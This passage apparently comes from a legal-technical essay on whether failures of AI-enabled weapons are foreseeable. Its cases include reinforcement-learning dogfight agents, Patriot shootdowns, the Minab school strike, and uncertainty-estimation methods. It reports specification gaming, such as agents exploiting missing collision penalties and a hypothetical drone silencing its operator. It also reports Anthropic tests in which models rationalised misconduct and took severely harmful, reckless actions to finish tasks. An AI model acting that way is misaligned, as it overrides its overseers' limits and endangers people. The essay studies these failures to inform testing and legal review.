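A plain target recogniser takes an image and returns a label and a confidence figure. It does not choose actions to raise a score, and it cannot block an off switch. It can still cause a massacre, through the distribution shift and shortcuts described earlier. Reinforcement learning becomes relevant when engineers use it to train the part that steers or fights, as they have for air combat. The last two rows of the table require a system closer to the general agents in Anthropic's tests, and even in those tests Anthropic found no attempt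 to evade oversight.

Some of the scenarios also have simpler explanations. Destroying a building site reduces "detected gunfire" only if the detector mistakes hammering for shots, so a better detector might solve the problem. The convoy drone would be a case of goal misgeneralization only if it could still track enemy vehicles but consistently pursued something else, such as any long column of lorries.

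Researchers draw these boundaries in different places. Shah and colleagues classify the X-ray networks, given earlier as an example of shortcut learning, as goal misgeneralization, while Rogero classifies them as reward hacking. The label matters less to a reviewer than the test, which under all three labels is to try the network on images from other hospitals.

Colijn and Podar are right that passing tests does not show what a system will do elsewhere. But their conclusion that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons is too broad, because it treats a recogniser that no longer learns and searches only a small area as the same problem as a self-directed planner.

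### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of this kind describes a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes refused permission to strike, and when its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. News outlets around the world reported this as a test result. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

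The thought experiment of a drone that silences its operator to score more points describes specification gaming, but it assumes that the drone may fire unless the operator vetoes the strike. Suppose there are 20 missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator forbids attacks on eight of them. A drone that obeys earns 12 points. Silencing the operator raises the total to 20 if the drone may fire whenever it receives no veto, but reduces it to zero if each strike needs explicit approval. The simulation would also have to let the drone attack its own side. Engineers can remove both conditions before training starts, and if they forgot, anyone watching the simulation would see the result.

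### Foreseeable in kind

Anthropic concluded that the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of failure. It had already seen earlier models rationalise misconduct and take reckless steps to finish a task, so this kind of failure was foreseeable. The circumstances in which it occurred were much harder to foresee. Anthropic's tests had not covered them, because nobody had tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits.

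English and Scottish judges have dealt with a similar gap in negligence cases. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that nobody could have expected, and was badly burned. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if the explosion was not. This civil law does not bind anyone applying IHL, but the proportionality rule also refers to expected harm and does not require people to foresee exactly how it will occur.

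The argument fails if the kind is too broad. "Learned systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal" is true of every learned controller, so it cannot help a reviewer choose between them. A more useful standard is whether the knowledge helps the reviewer decide what to test or restrict. The coin experiment meets this standard because it suggests a test, in which the reviewer finds out what stayed the same throughout training and varies it. Shah and colleagues warn that the list of such features is very long and includes things as general as the absence of a major war. A reviewer cannot vary all of them, but can reasonably begin with those that the planned operations will change.

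Knowing what kind of failure can occur is also not enough to predict how often it will. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%, though Anthropic is unsure how well these figures apply to real systems. Nobody had even these rough rates before the incidents. A commander who knows that a weapon may pursue the wrong goal, but not how often, cannot meaningfully estimate the expected civilian harm. The commander would have to restrict the weapon so tightly that it could do little damage even when pursuing the wrong goal, or leave it switched off.

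## AI dogfights from AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

The US military has used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that trained the CoinRun and CoastRunners agents, to produce software that flies fighter aircraft. In August 2020 one such agent beat an experienced American pilot in all five of their simulated fights, mostly by flying straight at him and shooting, an attack that training rules forbid pilots to make. Later agents have flown real jets, with pilots aboard who could take over. The organisers and one of the teams have published the rules of the 2020 simulation, so anyone can check whether the tactic could have been predicted from them.

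### How the agents learned

The AlphaDogfight Trials were the first step in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme meant to increase pilots' trust in combat software. Eight teams took part, ranging from Lockheed Martin to Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the contest, as DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*.

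Each fight was between two simulated F-16s, and an open-source model of flight physics determined their movements. The simulator took throttle and control-surface commands 50 times per simulated second and ran much faster than real time. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, put his agent's experience at 31 years of flight training.

The laboratory's best agents learned by self-play. Each new version fought frozen copies of earlier versions. Once it won often enough, the software added a copy to the pool of opponents. Strong opponents came up more often than weak ones, so the newest agent usually faced rivals near its own level. The laboratory combined this with curriculum learning, in which an agent masters an easy version of the task before moving to harder ones. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight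 Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed's team also started with easy scripted opponents and added better ones later.

Agents scored mainly by pointing their aircraft's nose at a moving opponent at close range, which an untrained agent hardly ever does. Lockheed therefore used reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps, like those that misled the CoastRunners boat. Its agent consisted of three separately trained networks and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. One of the three was rewarded for getting behind the opponent and staying there. The other two were rewarded for pointing at the opponent, whichever way the opponent was facing, and learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

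DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". It also limits what an agent can discover, because the developer has prescribed part of the solution. Other training choices can have unintended effects too. Lockheed's engineers made the aircraft ten times harder to destroy while training the two shooting networks, to give them more practice at close range. In the final, Lockheed's agent tended to break off its attack within 800 feet and manoeuvre for the next one, while its opponent kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect that the extra durability led it to favour future position over immediate damage. The agent's inputs also omitted the opponent's remaining health, so it could not detect when one more hit would win the fight.

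### The August 2020 final

On 20 August, Heron's agent beat Lockheed's 16 to 4. It then beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course, 5 to 0. Lockheed's agent also won its match against the instructor pilot 5 to 0.

Heron's agent turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew at it while firing and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the agent sometimes came within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. In training, American pilots normally may not approach within 500 feet of each other or face each other directly. The distance rule prevents accidents and is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the wreckage.

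The contest gave the software a large advantage. The simulator supplied the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor noise, while Banger had to follow the fight through a virtual-reality headset. Darcey readily concedes this and says the aim was to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously. The simulator did help Banger in one respect, because he held out longer in the last fight by pulling turns at nine times the force of gravity. In a real cockpit, those turns would have taken a heavy toll on him, as Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* points out.

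### Was the head-on attack a surprise?

Heron's engineers did not program the head-on attack, and Darcey says they did not know it would emerge. He explains that the agents in Heron's training league became so good at traditional manoeuvres that many fights ended in draws. Agents that shot on the first pass won more often, and the winners stayed in the league. Heron used a simple reward based mainly on the angle and distance to the target.

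The contest's scoring rules make the result much less surprising. An agent damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the agent's nose. At a distance of d feet, Pope and colleagues give the damage per second as

(3,000 − d) / 2,500

The damage per second rises from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet, whichever way the opponent is facing. If two aircraft approach each other at a constant v feet per second, an agent that holds its aim from 3,000 feet down to 500 does 1,250/v of damage in total. An agent that turns away at 1,750 feet for safety, halfway through the approach, gives up three quarters of that damage and will tend to lose to one that keeps going. Chasing the highest score therefore leads almost automatically to near misses, since at 500 feet, with a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour, the two aircraft are less than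 0.3 seconds from meeting.

The published rules did not discourage head-on attacks. A fight ended when time ran out or when one aircraft lost all its health, either to gunfire or by descending below 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues list no penalty for a collision or a near miss. Lockheed added its own penalty for getting too close, but only to the network that chased from behind, to stop it overshooting. Lockheed's agent also attacked head-on, although the two companies used different algorithms and rewards, which suggests that the shared rules caused the behavior.

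The tactic is only partly specification gaming. The agent exploited the lack of a penalty, but it also did what DARPA had asked for, and no 500-foot rule applies in a real war. Ben Bell, a senior engineer at Heron, told Sandboxx News that the agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk. It would accept a head-on pass if it had a 51% chance of a kill. An air force might take those odds with a cheap drone, but probably not with a pilot aboard. Bell added that engineers could make the agent weigh its own safety more heavily, so it was up to people to decide before training how much risk it should accept.

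An informed person with the scoring formula could have predicted that agents would attack from the front and come dangerously close. The 5 to 0 score was harder to predict, but a safety reviewer would not have needed to predict it. Although this reasoning is easier in hindsight, a reviewer could have asked beforehand what matters to a pilot and is missing from the score. Collisions are an obvious answer, and the strength of the airframe is another. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe and that engineers added one before the live dogfights. The Washington Times (2024) noted that nobody had yet trained the 2020 agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

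### From the simulator to a real jet

Agents trained in a simulator can come to rely on its quirks, much as the radar networks relied on the grass around the vehicles. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who then managed ACE, told The War Zone in 2021 that earlier projects had been brittle because their software depended on "digital artifacts" of the simulation.

Before any agent flew on a real aircraft, Lockheed's team moved its agent to a different type of graphics processor and found that identical networks with identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The team suspected that the chips rounded numbers differently. Over thousands of control commands, the differences grew until they sometimes changed who won a fight. The engineers dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places. A changed result in one fight need not alter the win rate over hundreds, but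 it means that freezing an agent's weights does not guarantee the same behaviour on every machine, so a reviewer should ask for tests on the hardware that the aircraft will carry.

The first real aircraft was the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aeroplanes. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew it over Edwards Air Force Base in California, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. One of the developers, Shield AI, had bought Heron the year before. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reported no major problems. He noted "some differences" from the simulations but did not say what they were.

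In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. That distance was twenty times that of the closest passes in the 2020 simulation. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the official totals of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Safety pilots aboard could disconnect the AI at any time but did not need to during the dogfights.

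### Building in the rules

For these flights, the engineers added many of the requirements that the 2020 contest had left out. A Pentagon statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* lists them. The safety requirements included staying within the aircraft's limits and avoiding the ground and other aircraft. The Pentagon classed others as ethical: combat training rules, weapons engagement zones (the region in which an agent may shoot) and clear avenues of fire, which keep friendly aircraft out of the shot's path.

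Officials have said little about how the agents learned these rules. They have mentioned rewards and corrections in simulation, and safety algorithms that engineers wrote into the software. If a rule is only a penalty in the reward, an agent can learn to break it when doing so earns more than the penalty takes away. Suppose a kill earns one point and flying inside the 500-foot limit loses 0.1. Training will then favour breaking the limit whenever that raises the chance of a kill by more than ten percentage points. An agent cannot make this trade if separate software enforces the limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a filter of this type met all 14 of its test points on the X-62A in September 2024, while a human pilot deliberately flew at the limits.

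DARPA reported that the AI broke no training rules during the campaign, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Officials would not disclose who won the dogfights, citing national security. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, acknowledged that there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, as Breaking Defense reported in *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024).

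The clean record is encouraging, but it comes from the people who ran the programme and covers only 21 flights. Even for a single unchanged system, 21 flights without a violation are statistically compatible with violations on up to about 13% of flights. Engineers also updated the software overnight and flew it again the next morning, changing an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the record covers a series of slightly different versions. The Pentagon described the work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods", so the assurance rested on training, tests and the two people in the cockpit.

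Valpiani explained in *AI and Test Pilot Duke It Out in Aerial Dogfight* that DARPA and the school chose dogfighting partly because its training rules and measures of success are well known. Engineers can write a 500-foot limit into a program and count how often an agent breaks it, but the treaty's ban on "excessive" civilian harm sets no numerical limit.

### Real sensors and longer ranges

The X-62A dogfights left out much of what makes air combat uncertain. Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent received the other aircraft's position and movements directly. Search, a military test pilot, estimates that such data may contain fewer than 100 values, while real sensors can produce megabits every second. Real radar warning receivers also raise false alarms, infrared cameras lose aircraft against a sky of similar brightness,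 and a jet's estimate of its own position gradually drifts when it loses satellite navigation. The X-62A also did not face opponents that were free to jam or deceive it.

The Air Force has since removed one of these simplifications. In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 training jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (AVweb, 2026). An intercept is simpler than a dogfight, and the official account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, doesn't mention any attempt by the target to hide or to jam the sensor, or give a figure for how often the agent lost track of the target. In a parallel test programme that month, the team tested improved safety rules to stop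 an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits that its users set. The next upgrade will add a radar.

In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the VENOM programme, which converts ordinary fighters into test aircraft. The VENOM kit fits standard jets without changes to their core software, whereas the X-62A is one of a kind. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reports that the programme is due to expand to several aircraft at once over the next one to two years.

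By September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights by AI as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. That step is large because pilots now do most of their air-to-air fighting at such distances, firing missiles at targets they see only on their sensors. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs in real war and how far people can trust it. The work is also moving towards aircraft without a safety pilot. Shield AI is one of two companies supplying mission software for the U.S. Air Force's new combat drones, according to the service's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*.

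### Which surprises matter to the law

Suppose a drone flown by Heron's agent meets an enemy fighter over the ocean, with no civilians nearby. The fighter is a military objective. Colliding with it may look strange to a pilot and would lose the air force an expensive machine, but the tactic raises hardly any question under IHL, because the rules on distinction and proportionality do not protect the attacker's own equipment.

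The Protocol's rules on attacks cover air warfare that may affect civilians on land, so anyone who authorises a fight above a town has to consider falling aircraft and stray shells. The 2020 agents could not have learned to do this, because the simulation checked only angle and distance instead of modelling shells, and treated the ground only as a minimum altitude. An agent with that training would fight the same way above a suburb as above a desert.

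A commander can reduce the risk by restricting the area, as with a loitering munition, but a dogfight moves quickly. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the X-62A flew at more than 550 miles an hour when it carried Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, in May 2024. At that speed an aircraft covers about nine miles a minute, so the permitted area would have to lie well away from towns.

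A passing airliner would not have appeared in the inputs to the 2020 agents, which described only two aircraft. Both sides in a dogfight have accepted the risk of a drone flying within 100 feet of an enemy fighter, but an airliner's passengers have not accepted that risk. Article 57 of the Protocol requires armed forces to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in air operations. Developers could test whether an agent endangers civil aircraft by adding them to the simulation and measuring how closely the agent approaches them.

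The dogfights provide almost no evidence on the most serious question, the choice of target, because the agents fought a single opponent that people had chosen for them. Beyond visual range, somebody or something has to decide what a distant sensor contact is. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Skill at manoeuvring does not prevent such mistakes. If a person selects the target and the agent only flies the attack, most of the legal judgement stays with that person. If the agent chooses among several contacts, it needs a recogniser, with the weaknesses already found in the Air Force's missile program and the MSTAR networks.

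Human supervision may not help much once the fight has begun. Kendall argued in December 2023 that people can watch what the AI is doing but will lose if they try to intervene. Two jets 3,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 miles an hour meet in 1.7 seconds, which supports his argument for close combat. The commander must therefore choose the target and the area, and account for other air traffic, before releasing the agent. Beyond visual range there is usually more time, so the case for requiring a person to approve each shot is stronger.

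Article 42 of the Protocol prohibits attacks on a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress. The 2020 simulation did not test compliance with this rule. Each fight ended as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero, so no agent had to stop shooting while a pilot escaped. Any reviewer who knows the article can foresee this problem and ask for simulated fights that continue after the kill, with a parachute drifting through the gun's cone.

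## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and what counts as a foreseeable failure

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen. Nobody stepped in, whereas a pilot could take over in the live dogfight tests if the software went wrong. Patriot did not use machine learning; engineers had written its rules by hand. Its automatic firing mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. The shootdowns are still relevant to weapons that use machine learning, because investigators traced the causes and published much of what they found.

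### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should reply automatically with a code, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

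The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just Iraq's. The Patriot crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but their training had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

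The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The battery's equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 worked, but the Tornado did not respond.

The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power. Ground crew had tested it before take-off and the navigator had checked the switches, but some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The air forces had a procedure for returning with a broken IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew the IFF had failed.

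### The F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before the system could fire. But on 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to its aircraft carrier.

In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker and found White's jet.

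The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that US Central Command described the events differently. In its version, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the matching reports made everyone more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch. Central Command did not explain why a jet had looked like a much faster missile. On either account, the second battery's agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed if the same disturbance or software had misled both batteries.

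The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine missiles and destroyed at least eight. It also hit two friendly aircraft, which is a low rate per friendly flight (about one in 20,000) but a high share of its eleven engagements. This is the effect of prior shift, which occurred here without any learned component. The board judged that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

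### Three levels of foreseeability

The British ministry spoke of "unique circumstances", according to FlightGlobal (2004). The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of Mode 4 was "not exactly a surprise", because it had appeared in many training exercises. Both descriptions can be right, because the faults may never have occurred together before, even though people knew about most of them individually.

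Failures can be sorted into three levels of foreseeability. The first is a known failure in known conditions, where people know that the system fails and can tell when the conditions for failure are present. An example is a recogniser that has already failed its snow tests and is about to be used in snow. The second is a known kind of failure on an unknown occasion, where people know that such failures happen but not when or how often. The third is an unconceived failure, which is of a kind nobody had thought of.

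| Cause | What people knew or could have checked | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 codes not loaded | A check of the battery would have shown it | Known failure |
| Battery cut off from the wider air picture | Its equipment was still in transit | Known failure |
| Aircraft not answering on Mode 4 | Poor results in many exercises | Known kind |
| Broad classification criteria | Planners could have compared them with the landing procedure | Known kind |
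| False missile tracks | False alarms in the 1991 Gulf War | Known kind |
| Crews trusting the software too much | Research on automation before 1992 | Known kind |
| "Ready" order that caused automatic firing | A rehearsal would have revealed it | Known kind |
| IFF power failure without a cockpit warning | Investigators noticed it only after the crash | Closest to unconceived |

The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to base. Anyone who had both the landing procedure and the classification criteria could have simulated a normal landing and seen whether the computer classified it as a missile. A learned recogniser has no written criteria to compare with the procedure, but the simulated landing would test it just as well.

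False tracks had a long history. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* quotes a soldier who spent two hours in a chemical suit in 1991 because radar had misidentified returning American bombers as Scud missiles. The television reporter Robert Riggs, who accompanied a Patriot battery in 2003, recalled in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that some targets on the screens "didn't exist at all in time and space" and that others were American aircraft.

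Hawley had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper about the dangers of relying on the automatic mode. An investigator later told him that he had predicted in it everything that happened to Patriot in the war. That is an overstatement, since nobody could predict a missing code or a dead power supply from the tendency of operators to trust automation too much. But similar incidents had occurred in operational tests between the two wars, which is stronger evidence that the Army could have known.

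Even the hidden power failure is hard to classify. Every engineer knew that a part can fail without warning, but the possibility that this power supply could fail without lighting the lamp was apparently new. As with the game agents, a useful description suggests a test. An engineer could have cut the power in each possible way and watched the lamp, so the case for calling this failure unconceived is weak.

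A failure can also recur after investigators have explained it. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new Patriot software. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down one friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

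### What the law requires at each level

Killing friendly forces by mistake is not normally a breach of international humanitarian law, whose rules on attacks mainly protect civilians. The legal questions would arise if an airliner had been on the Tornado's path.

If the crew knew that their battery could not identify friendly or civilian aircraft, they would have to correct the fault, hold fire, or count the likely deaths when judging whether the attack was proportionate. Someone who fired despite knowing this might face prosecution.

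Once a kind of failure is known, the duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify the target becomes more demanding. Simulating a landing is feasible for almost any air force. Where a test is impossible, users can tighten the limits on the weapon or assume a pessimistic error rate, but they can't reasonably assume that an unmeasured rate is zero.

When a weapon could have been tested, whether ignorance of its flaws is an excuse depends on the person's role. The reasonable-person standard refers to the information available to the commander, and a battery commander cannot organise a test programme in the middle of a war. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. That finding is compatible with the British criticisms, most of which concern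 the rules and training the crew had received.

A defence ministry has years to test a weapon and, under Article 36, a duty to find out whether its use would be lawful. It can't sensibly use avoidable ignorance as a defence, because a state would then improve its legal position by testing less. This argument is not settled law, since Article 36 prescribes no particular tests and lawyers disagree about how far an honest and reasonable mistake relieves a state of responsibility.

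People can't be expected to foresee the details of a failure no one has thought of, but they can foresee that an opaque system will sometimes surprise them. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that users who don't know which mistakes are possible may be unable to set limits that address them. They also accept that using such a system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to danger. Users can still set limits that work whatever the mistake is, such as a small search area.

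How foreseeable a failure is can change over time. Since May 2004, when the British Ministry of Defence published its summary of the inquiry into the Tornado shootdown, any air force could have known that an identification friend or foe (IFF) set may lose power without warning the crew.

### The school at Minab

Unlike the Patriot crew, who had a minute to act, the planners of the American strike on the school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 were targeting a fixed building, and their information about it was years out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

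Closer to the strike, the military also ignored warnings in the database that the information was old, according to a CNN investigation relayed by Sgourdou (2026) for HuffPost Greece. The American procedure includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone carried it out. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that in February the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

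This puts Minab at the lower end of the scale. Outdated target data was a known kind of failure, and if the reports about the warnings are correct, people had been warned of it in this case. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the strike with earlier American attacks in Afghanistan on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified people in 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That judgement was based on preliminary findings, but later reports have strengthened it.

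The role of AI is less certain. In March, former officials told Semafor that humans were to blame. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings, and press reports also mentioned over-reliance on AI. Larry Lewis, who had briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot two decades earlier, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error.

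AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a second strike, at Lamerd. The mission named the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), written for a campaigning website, reports that the mission rejected the explanation that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. This is consistent with the accounts of outdated data, in which the missile hit the building that planners had selected. An American official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the failures went back years and involved several layers. It may therefore be hard to show that any one person knew enough to be guilty, even if the armed forces as a whole had the information.

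### Two kinds of uncertainty

The Minab database could flag old entries because each entry had a date. A learned recogniser would need some other way to detect when it is unreliable. Its confidence score is a poor guide because it can stay high when conditions change. Researchers have therefore tried to separate two sources of uncertainty.

Irreducible uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the input itself. If a tarpaulin hides a vehicle, more training on similar pictures won't reveal what is under it, though a closer look might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. A recogniser that has never seen a zebra-striped lorry could learn to identify one from examples.

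A common way to estimate the difference is an ensemble, a group of models that engineers train separately on the same task. For two classes, the uncertainty of a prediction p can be measured by its entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. If p̄ is the average prediction of the models, then

epistemic part = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)

Suppose four models each give a 50% chance that a vehicle is a launcher. The entropy of the average prediction is 1 bit and the average entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero. All the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity of the picture. If two models instead give a 100% chance and the other two give 0%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each model's own entropy is zero, so the epistemic part is 1 bit. An operator might send the drone closer in the first case and should distrust the recogniser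 in the second.

The method fails when all the models make the same mistake. Models trained on the MSTAR radar images could all have learned to identify vehicles by the surrounding grass. They would then confidently misidentify a tractor if the grass around it resembled the grass around a military target in those images. Their agreement would be no better evidence than agreement between two Patriot batteries misled by the same interference.

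### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection addresses the problem more directly. A detector scores how unusual each input is, based for example on the recogniser's confidence or on how far the network's internal description of the image is from those of the training images. The system treats any input that scores above a threshold as unfamiliar. Engineers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts.

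How many unfamiliar objects a recogniser accepts as familiar depends on how different they look from its training classes. In the OpenOOD benchmark of 2023, Jingyang Zhang and colleagues added detectors to a network trained on a large collection of photographs. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, the best detector picked out the unfamiliar one about 96% of the time if it looked very different from the training classes, but only about 78% of the time if it looked similar. Guessing would give 50%. Later detectors have done better, but similar-looking objects are the ones that matter for weapons, because a recogniser could mistake a crane lorry with its boom lowered for a launcher.

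Yucen Lily Li and colleagues raise a deeper objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). They argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot be expected to recognise unfamiliar ones. It learns the features that separate its own classes, such as cats from dogs, and an aeroplane with one of those features can receive a confident label. Detectors that rely on confidence measure how hard an input is to classify rather than whether it is unfamiliar, and those that rely on distance in the model's internal representations have a similar flaw. Larger models, more data, better estimates of epistemic uncertainty and training on sample outliers did not remove the problem.

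Sometimes a simpler check is better. Shaya, for example, suggests referring a radar image to an analyst if the system has no training images from a similar angle. This takes a few lines of ordinary code and doesn't require estimating how unusual the image is. Such checks work only for conditions that somebody thought to record, so the detector is still needed for other kinds of failure.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

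Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s, produces a set of possible labels instead of one, such as {launcher} or {launcher, lorry}. The set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the correct label with a chosen probability.

Engineers take n labelled images that they kept out of training and calculate a score for each, which is high when the correct label looks implausible to the model. To allow an error rate α, they put the scores in order and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. For a new image x, the set contains every label whose score is at most q. Then

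P(the set for x contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

With n = 999 and α = 1%, q is the 990th score. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, and in that case the correct label is in the set. The argument works for any model, though a poor model produces larger sets.

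The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old images and the new one are equally probable in any order. A change of season or camera breaks this assumption. If the new images follow a different distribution, the guaranteed probability can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. This distance is probably close to 1 between oblique and overhead pictures, which would make the guarantee worthless. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee by reweighting the old images, but this requires knowing how much more or less common each kind of image is in the new place.

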